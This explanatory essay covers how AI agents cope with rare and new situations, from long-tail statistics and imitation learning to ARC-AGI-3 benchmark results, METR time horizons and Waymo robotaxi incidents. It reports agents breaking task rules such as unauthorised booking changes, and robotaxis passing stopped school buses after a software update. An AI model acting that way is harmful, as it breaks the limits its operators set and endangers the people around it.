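# How AI agents handle rare situations, alone and with other agents

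## Rare situations, and what other agents add to them

An AI agent is a system that observes a situation, chooses actions and affects what happens next, such as a robot that delivers groceries along a city pavement. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to turn camera images into wheel movements. A learning algorithm now usually derives this rule from recorded or simulated experience. The training distribution is the set of situations in that experience and how often each occurred. For the robot, it might include several hundred thousand pedestrians, many kerbs and parked bicycles, some dogs on leads, and only one man carrying a wardrobe.

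Training usually minimises the average error, so common sights such as pedestrians count for far more than rare ones such as a wardrobe in the street. A policy can therefore score very well and still have no sensible response to the wardrobe. Researchers who want more than a good average aim for robust generalisation, which means acceptable behaviour in situations that training did not cover, including the worst of them. This is hard even for one agent on an empty street. Streets, markets and offices also contain other agents, which change the problem in ways that a single agent's average score does not reflect.

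### The long tail, and what it is not

The case of the man with the wardrobe belongs to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what an agent meets. Words follow the same pattern. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) reports that Shakespeare's known works run to 884,647 words. He used 31,534 different words, and nearly half of them, 14,376, appear only once. Photographs are similar. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes the class "bird" as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species, birds in close-up, and birds in foliage or against the sky. A large collection will hold many pictures from some subpopulations, one from others, and none from still others.

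A situation can be troublesome because it is rare, because it is new, or because an opponent chose it, and people often confuse these reasons.

A rare situation seldom occurs where the agent works, but training may well have included it, as it included the wardrobe. A new situation, usually called out-of-distribution, is one that training covered hardly or not at all, and it can be common in use. If the company ships its robot from Paris to London, the robot will meet traffic from the unfamiliar side at every crossing. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. A situation that an opponent chooses has no fixed frequency. If a teenager discovers that the robot stops for good when someone sets a traffic cone in front of it, he can create that situation every afternoon, however rare cones were in the training data,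 and a very small average error doesn't protect the robot against him.

### Estimating the share of unseen situations

A simple formula estimates how often situations missing from a body of data will turn up, even though nobody can list them. Good (1953) published it for samples of animals in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* and credited it to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation will be of a kind not in the data is approximately n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the data and N is the total number of observations. If the robot company has logged 1,000,000 encounters and 20,000 kinds occur once each, the estimated chance is 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 2%.

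The robot's record of situations it has met can be used to estimate the chance that its next encounter will be of a new kind. If a kind of situation has probability p, the chance that it is absent from N encounters and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)^N. The chance that it occurs exactly once in the N encounters is Np(1 − p)^(N−1), so its expected contribution to n₁/N is p(1 − p)^(N−1). The two expressions differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare kind. Summed over all kinds, the estimate n₁/N is very slightly too high on average. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) gives a known limit on this bias, which works out at 2/(N + 1), or about two in a million for the robot company. Chance variation in any one sample matters more, since it shrinks only with the square root of N.

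More data of the same sort shortens the tail slowly. For Shakespeare, the formula gives 14,376 / 884,647, or 1.6%. Efron and Thisted estimated that a second body of work of the same length would contain about 11,460 new words, with an expected error of less than 150. That is more than a third of the vocabulary of the first body. They could not put an upper limit on the number of words he knew, because a million further words, each so rare that all of them together would appear about once in the existing works, would barely change the counts.

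The estimate assumes that old and new observations are independent draws from one distribution. Efron and Thisted warn that their figures would not hold if the newly discovered works turned out to be business letters. Similarly, the robot company's 2% applies to the streets it logged, and does not apply in London or against the teenager. Small samples also make the estimate unstable. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) work through a case in which a language model answers one question fifteen times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. This is close to the 21% that they assumed as the truth, but one singleton more or fewer would have moved it to 27% or 13%. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator of the unseen share is consistent for every possible distribution, as *Concentration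 inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) records.

The estimate also depends on what someone decides to count as a kind. Treating a man with a wardrobe and a man with a mattress as the same kind of encounter lowers n₁, and therefore the estimate. Feldman notes that the subpopulations that matter to a learning algorithm need not match any category a person would choose. The formula also measures only frequency, so the 2% includes harmless encounters, such as odd hats, along with dangerous ones, such as open manholes. Measuring the harmful part directly takes far more experience, which is why robotaxi companies need so many miles to estimate how often their rarest crashes happen.

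### Why learned policies fail in the tail

The simplest reason is that there are too few examples to learn from, and Feldman's theory makes this precise. In a data set of n pictures, a subpopulation may supply only one picture. If the subpopulation's true frequency is around 1/n, more such pictures will come along, and remembering this one's label will help to classify them. If the picture is an outlier, similar ones will almost never appear again, and remembering its label gains nothing. The algorithm can't tell these cases apart from a single picture, so to learn the useful labels it must memorise the useless ones as well. In Feldman's definition, an algorithm has memorised an example's label if it is much more likely to predict that label correctly when trained with the example than when trained without it.

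Failing to fit rare samples can raise an algorithm's error rate substantially. Feldman calculates this for a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i (a long-tailed Zipf distribution). About 17% of the samples are then the only one of their kind. An algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible algorithm's. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%.

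In much of the tail, an agent's behaviour therefore depends on one precedent per kind of situation. That precedent helps only if the next instance resembles it in the features the policy uses. If the man in the recordings carried his wardrobe upright, a wardrobe carried on its side may not match. Some evidence comes from systems trained with differential privacy, which guarantees that no single record noticeably changes the result and so limits memorisation. Feldman cites work by Papernot and colleagues in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on the harder SVHN set of house numbers. These overall figures fit the theory but do not show that the lost accuracy was on rare pictures, though he also points to findings that less frequent subgroups lose more accuracy.

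*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a network can combine rare examples it has memorised, which would make a single precedent more useful than it looks. However, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), memorising hurts when many labels are wrong, and it is unclear how far some of the theoretical settings apply to typical data sets.

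An agent can also fail because it relies on cues that are usually but not always right, even when it has plenty of data. Suppose that of 1,000 dark patches on the pavement, 999 are shadows and one is an open hole. A policy that drives over every dark patch is wrong only once in a thousand times. Learning the fainter cues that distinguish holes from shadows, such as a missing edge or an odd depth reading, would barely reduce the average error that training minimises. Ten times as many recordings would not change the ratio of holes to shadows. The robot has no warning and does not slow down, because the scene looks like one the policy has handled hundreds of times.

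### Errors that lead to further errors

Feldman's theory concerns single predictions. An agent makes a long series of them, and each one affects what it observes next. Imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, shows what can follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in situations that the expert meets. Writing J for the total expected cost of a task, the bound is

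J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

One factor of T arises because the policy can make its first error at any of the T steps. The other arises because that error may lead the policy into situations the expert never encountered, where it has no examples to follow and, in the worst case, gets every remaining step wrong. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives 0.1 expected errors per task, while the bound allows an extra cost of 10.

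This bound is only an upper limit, but errors can in fact compound. Ross and colleagues quote a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which a wrong output becomes the next input. With the same T and ε, his formula gives about 4.7 expected errors, forty-seven times the naive figure.

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose training the learner on the situations that its own mistakes produce. They call this method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

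1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, and the system records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. A new policy learns from all the data gathered so far, and the cycle returns to step 2.

After a number of rounds, the designers keep the policy that does best in validation. Its extra cost grows with uTε instead of T²ε. Here ε is now measured on the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can return to familiar situations within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task length T. If one error can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large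 as T, in which case the extra cost again grows with T²ε.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a floating track that karts can fall off. A policy that copied a human driver did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. The results in Super Mario Bros. were more mixed. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its examples didn't show how to get over one from right against it, and a policy that merely copied the expert often got stuck there. DAgger taught the policy to get free, which greatly increased its average distance, to about 3,000 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

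DAgger requires an expert who can label strange situations and a setting where the learner can safely make mistakes. It also covers only the states the learner reaches during training, so it provides no labels for a hole in the pavement or a rival company's robot if the learner never encounters them there.

### How other agents enlarge the problem

Part of the difficulty is that using more agents creates more chances for one of them to meet a situation it cannot handle. If each agent has a 1% chance of meeting such a situation during a task, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 4.9% for 5 agents and 18.2% for 20. A task that needs all 20 agents to do their part would therefore fail about 18% of the time, even though each agent is 99% reliable.

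Agents' situations also combine. If each of three agents can be in any of 1,000 kinds of situation, together they can be in a billion combinations (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000), and a log of a million joint observations can contain at most one in a thousand of them. This figure overstates the difficulty, since many combinations do not matter. For example, how a robot crosses a kerb does not depend on what another robot is doing across town. But examining each agent's situation separately does not always reveal which combinations do matter.

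Samvelyan (2024) studies this in two-player games of laser tag and car racing in his University College London doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*. He measures difficulty by regret, the gap between the best achievable score in a situation and the score the agent got. For each agent, he identifies the opponent and the playing field that look hardest when taken separately, then separately measures which pair has the highest regret overall. His training method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps a separate store of difficult playing fields for each opponent and trains on the pairs. Because the games are purely competitive, they do not show how often partners produce such pairs, but the same reasoning applies to partners.

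The third difficulty is that a partner, meaning another agent or a person with whom an agent must cooperate, is part of the environment. What happens after the robot moves left depends on what the oncoming robot does. In symbols, the probability of the next situation s′, given situation s and action a, is a sum over the partner's possible actions b:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) × π(b | s),

where π is the partner's policy. If the partner's maker installs an update, π changes, and the robot undergoes a distribution shift although the street looks exactly as it did the day before. A Good-Turing estimate based on the old partner no longer applies.

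Conventions make this worse. A convention is an arbitrary way of acting that works only if everyone involved follows it, such as passing on the right rather than the left. Robots trained only with copies of themselves (self-play) will settle on one side and get little practice at dealing with robots that settled on the other. Two fleets that each run faultlessly on their own can then block each other on an otherwise empty pavement. Researchers test for this weakness by having separately trained agents play together (cross-play) in games such as Overcooked and Hanabi.

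Similar agents can also fail at the same time for the same reason, which is called correlated failure. Agents that learned from the same data lack the same kinds of examples, and if they also run the same policy, they will respond to a given situation in much the same way. If 20 agents each have a 1% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is 0.2, whether the agents are independent or are copies that all meet the same situation. With independent agents, at least one fails 18.2% of the time, but many almost never fail at once. With perfectly matched copies, none fail 99% of the time, and all 20 fail the other 1%. The copies have incidents less often, but those incidents are harder to handle, because a staff that can rescue one robot an hour may not reach 20 stranded ones in time. Real fleets fall between these extremes, and the failure rate of a single agent does not show where.

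### When other agents help

An agent isn't always better off alone, because other agents can notice and correct its errors. The mathematics of compounding errors suggests that this could help a great deal. Suppose a partner reliably returns the robot to familiar situations within five steps of any mistake. Each mistake then affects at most about five steps instead of the rest of the task, and in the example with T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the upper bound on the extra loss drops from 10 to 0.5. Ross and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect while gathering their Mario data. When the planning program took control for a small and shrinking part of the time, it freed Mario from places where he was stuck and so produced more varied examples. The resulting policy travelled slightly farther, averaging a distance of 3,030 against 2,980.

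But help can also introduce errors. If an agent errs in 1% of its decisions and a checker catches nine out of ten of those errors, errors remain in 0.1% of decisions. If the checker also wrongly overrules 1% of the sound decisions, it adds 0.99%, and the pair errs in 1.09% of cases, slightly more than the agent alone. A useful checker must therefore raise few false alarms, and it must act before the damage is done. It must also be able to see what the first agent missed. A copy of the same policy is a poor choice because it is liable to mistake the hole for a shadow too. A majority vote among agents also depends on the agents being able to see what others miss.

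## ARC-AGI-3: one agent in an unfamiliar game

A delivery robot that moves from Paris to London meets situations that are common there but new to it. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent handles unfamiliar situations like these, without rare events or other agents complicating the result. The ARC Prize Foundation published the test in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The test puts an agent in a small video game it has not seen before, gives it no instructions, and counts the actions it takes to win.

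### How the games work

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the agent acts. Nobody tells it what the keys do, which shapes matter or what counts as winning, so it must use some of its actions to find out. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals.

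The opening level is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later levels combine the rules a player has learned. In the public game ls20, random key presses win the first level once in 355 tries. The foundation's limit on random wins for levels in general was once in 10,000 tries.

The game tu93 shows how an agent can work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The model GPT-6 Astra, which could write and run code in this trial, first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move. Another program compared the predictions with what appeared on the screen, which would expose a wrong guess about a rule.

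The score compares the agent with people who are also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a maximum of 1.15. An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. In the public game vc33, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth about 50. Five extra actions would reduce the score to 83% on a 50-action level and to 20% on a four-action level. Each level is weighted by its number, so an agent that completes only the first four of five levels can get at most 10/15 of the marks, or 67%.

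ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Every game is therefore solvable without training, but a typical person may not solve them all. The baseline is the median among only the players who completed the level, so an agent that scores 100% has done better than many of the people who took part.

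### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The official scores come from 55 semi-private games that the foundation keeps for testing commercial models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%, based on a rescoring in April. In the original results, reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. The March rules compared agents with the second-best of ten players, a harder standard than the median.

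Progress was slow at first. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. EconoTimes (2026) still reported both scores on 28 October.

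Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from running the same model in different harnesses, not from improvement over time. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model retains between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. In the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9% at a lower effort setting and 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". Most of the difference therefore seems to come from what Astra could retain between moves.

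Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

It is less clear which harness is the fairer test. In July, OpenAI argued that the official set-up had handicapped Sol by discarding its reasoning after every action, and reported 38.3% with two settings changed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a tripling, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so the two figures may not cover the same games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted settings that any customer can use but ruled out software built for the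 test. His distinction is well founded, because with a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Astra's 99.9% is the better guide to what it can do in use, while its 62.7% is better for comparing it with earlier models.

### What the rise supports

The scores are good evidence that agents have become much better at learning the rules of a new environment. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it cannot have won by trying everything. The semi-private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so memorising the public games would not be enough.

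Some of the gain may still come from familiarity with this type of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, although nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 gained far less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

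We also learn little from the test about the situations in which a delivery robot is most likely to do harm. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can tell from the first frame that it does not know the rules. The robot that mistakes an open hole for a shadow has no such warning, because the hole appears in the middle of an otherwise ordinary day. A wrong move in the games usually loses only a few points, and a player who gets stuck can restart the level. The guards in tu93 are a kind of opponent, but ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic mechanics, so there is no partner whose behavior might change after an update.

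A set of 55 games also cannot reveal rare failures. An agent that failed one such game in twenty would still have about a 6% chance of winning all 55. An agent that failed one in a thousand would win them all about 95% of the time, and would then have the same score as an agent that never failed.

### Success on average and success every time

The research organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*) and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Tasks must therefore be less than a tenth as long for the model to succeed 80%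 of the time instead of half the time.

*tdko's Shortform* gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes.

That comparison is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, the 50% estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 but only 11% for Opus 4.5, which removed much of the gap between them. The 80% horizon has also grown. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes.

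METR's method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both fall in that range, so a small change in either model's success rate could change its horizon a lot.

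Horizons at high reliability are even harder to estimate. If METR's assumption held for even the shortest tasks, Opus 4.5's two horizons would imply a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Fithian's result is one reason not to take that number literally, but the estimate illustrates how little we can infer from a 50% horizon about work in which one failure in a hundred is too many.

Time horizons also don't measure how consistently a model succeeds at the same task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The first always solves the same 80% of its tasks, so its users can learn which tasks not to give it. The second has a 20% chance of failing any task on each run, so it will complete a given task five times in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

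Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. If p is the share of runs in which a model solves a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

A model that solves a task in all five runs, or in none, gets a consistency score of 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Because a model that always fails also scores 1, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

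Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether the models coped with reworded instructions and technical faults, and whether the models' stated confidence matched their results. Over 24 months, the combined reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on the general-assistant tasks. But recent models broke fewer rules, such as the ban on unauthorised changes to bookings. The researchers excluded these violations from the combined score because an average can hide rare but disastrous failures.

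The study used only two sets of tasks and one harness for each. It also didn't test Opus 5 or Astra, so it doesn't show whether the agents that did so well in unfamiliar games are also more consistent. Naam offers some evidence from real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's internal data that the 80% horizon on the company's own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

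For agents that can change files or spend money, even completing a task five times in a row may not be enough to show reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes counting a series of runs as successful only if every run completes the task, leaves stored data correct, and causes no side effects.

### What a robust agent must have learned

No finite set of games can cover every change an agent might meet. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, instead assume that an agent already does well under a very large set of changes. They prove that it must have learned a causal model, which describes which things influence which others, and how strongly. Correlations are not enough, because they show that holes and dark patches go together on a pavement but not whether painting a patch dark would make a hole.

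The proof considers an environment with a finite number of variables, such as the weather, the time of day and the state of the pavement. A shift changes one or more of these variables by a fixed rule, for instance by turning every shadow into a hole, or applies several such changes at random with known probabilities. The agent is told which shift has occurred and gets no chance to practise. Its regret must stay below some limit δ under every shift of this kind. Two further assumptions apply:

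- The best decision must depend on how likely the various states of the environment are. If stopping were always best, the robot would need to know nothing.
- The agent's decision must not affect any of the variables that determine its payoff. Recognising a hole fits this assumption, whereas digging one does not.

If the agent's regret is zero, its decisions under all these shifts are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences its payoff. This holds for almost all such tasks, except in environments with finely tuned probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links.

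The robot's decisions can reveal how common it thinks holes are. Suppose that one dark patch in 1,000 is a hole, that all patches look alike, and that falling into a hole is 100 times as bad as taking a detour. The robot should then drive on only while the chance of a hole is below 1%. Now suppose an observer replaces a share q of the patches with holes and tells the robot what q is. The chance of a hole becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.001, which reaches 1% when q is about 0.9%. If the observer raises q gradually and the robot switches to detours at that point, the observer can calculate that the robot had assumed one patch in 1,000 was a hole. Richens and Everitt's proof uses such switching points to recover all the probabilities and causal links.

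The theorem shows that an agent cannot be robust in this sense without the causal knowledge, but it does not provide a way to train such an agent, and the training data may not contain that knowledge. A million recordings can establish precisely how often two things occur together without showing which causes the other. Finding that out generally requires experiments or further assumptions. Rewarding an agent for doing well in many environments encourages it to learn a causal model, but as Richens and Everitt point out, the reward cannot supply information missing from the data.

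Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 loosely fits the theorem. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand. But Astra worked out the rules by experimenting during the game, whereas the agent in the theorem must do well without practice. Moves in a game also change what happens next, which the second assumption excludes. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. It also shows that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without having learned how its actions change the world.

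The second assumption also excludes many encounters with other agents. If an oncoming robot moves aside because of what the delivery robot does, the delivery robot's decision has changed something that affects its own payoff, so Richens and Everitt's theorem no longer applies.

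## Waymo's robotaxis and rare road events

On public roads, an agent meets rare situations during ordinary driving and cannot start over after a mistake. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi company in the United States. It runs nearly 4,000 driverless cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. These cars crash less often than human drivers, but they have driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and through lanes that road crews had closed.

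### How a robotaxi decides what to do

A robotaxi's software has to perceive the street, predict what will happen on it and plan a path. To perceive the street, it combines data from several sensors, because each has weaknesses. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* describes them. Lidar builds a precise three-dimensional picture by timing the return of laser pulses, but it can perform poorly in heavy rain and fog. Radar works in bad weather and measures speed well, but it is poor at distinguishing similar objects. Cameras can read signs and signals, though glare and darkness impair them.

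The prediction system estimates what each nearby road user will do over the next few seconds. It might give a cyclist a 90% chance of riding straight on and a 10% chance of turning. The planner then picks a path and a speed, weighing progress against traffic rules and the risk of a collision. A car can fail in a rare situation even if it sees everything correctly, because it can misjudge what another road user intends or prioritize the wrong consideration.

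A car can ask for remote assistance, but this helps only if the car detects that it is unsure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) defines remote assistance as information or advice from a person elsewhere. The car still does the driving. The NTSB also records that after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

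### How many miles it takes to measure a rare harm

If a certain harm has probability p per mile, the chance that a car drives n miles without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if a car drives n miles and the harm never happens, the 95% upper bound on the harm's rate is 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

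Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out what this means for deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet has a lower rate, the fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, even if the cars were in fact much safer than people.

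The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo changes its software regularly, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. For example, a software update caused some of the school bus violations described below.

Rarity also makes training harder, as Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. If a dangerous encounter happens once in a million miles and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy after every 10,000 miles, about 99% of these batches contain no such encounter and hold almost no information about how to handle it. A batch that does contain one may change the policy sharply based on the incidental details of a single event. Averaging over more miles reduces this noise slowly. The relative error in an estimate of the event's frequency is roughly 1/√(np), where n is the number of miles and p is the probability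 of the event per mile, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 events, or 100 million miles.

Feldman's long tail is difficult because it contains so many kinds of situation. The curse of rarity applies even to a single kind that engineers fully understand, and it gets worse as the cars improve. Each time developers halve the rate of dangerous encounters, they need twice as many miles to collect the same number of examples.

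### The crash record

Ordinary crashes happen often enough to compare crash rates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. Smart Cities Dive reports the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Some press reports give a lower figure than the study's 68%, such as the "roughly 65 percent" in Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026).

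Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers took a good deal of judgement, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. For most of the study period, 2021 to 2024, robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that a driver would never mention to the police. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and decided that a reasonable person would probably have reported 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. With a count of 64, chance variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76%. However, people leave around half of all crashes unreported, which makes the human rate look lower than it is.

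The average also combines very different results across cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively few miles, its crash rate was 4% above the human rate.

The IIHS found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, close to the 79% that Waymo had calculated for its first 56.7 million driverless miles, according to Claims Journal (2026). Waymo also claims 94% fewer serious-injury crashes, but that figure deserves more caution because it is the company's own and is based on fewer events, since serious injuries are much rarer than crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers injury rates because nobody is inside to be hurt. During the study period, Waymo's driverless cars also stayed off freeways, which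 account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

None of this shows whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Even if they drove 50 million miles without a death, the upper bound on their death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in the RAND calculation. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 58% chance of driving that far without a death.

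Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. An opinion article in Streetsblog gives the examples of robotaxis blocking emergency crews or passing school buses. This omission matters most for rare harm, because a car can repeat a dangerous mistake many times before anyone gets hurt.

### School buses in Austin

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had this rule and another against holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The two rules conflicted in autumn 2025. Waymo explained how in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

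A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. Afterwards, a car that was yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software already contained the rule about priority vehicles, but the rule caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed. The update to the prediction software affected the driving policy much as a change in the bus drivers would have.

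Waymo installed a software fix for illegal school bus passing on its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the city's school district, Austin ISD, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had written on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one case, a student was still in the road when the car drove past. The five do not prove that the fix failed, since some cars may not have received it yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving at the beginning and end of the school day. Waymo refused but agreed to a recall of 3,067 vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) and the filing.

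A later violation occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB found that the human remote agent answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. The software had correctly flagged its uncertainty, and the human check introduced the error. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car.

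Another Waymo vehicle passed an Austin bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

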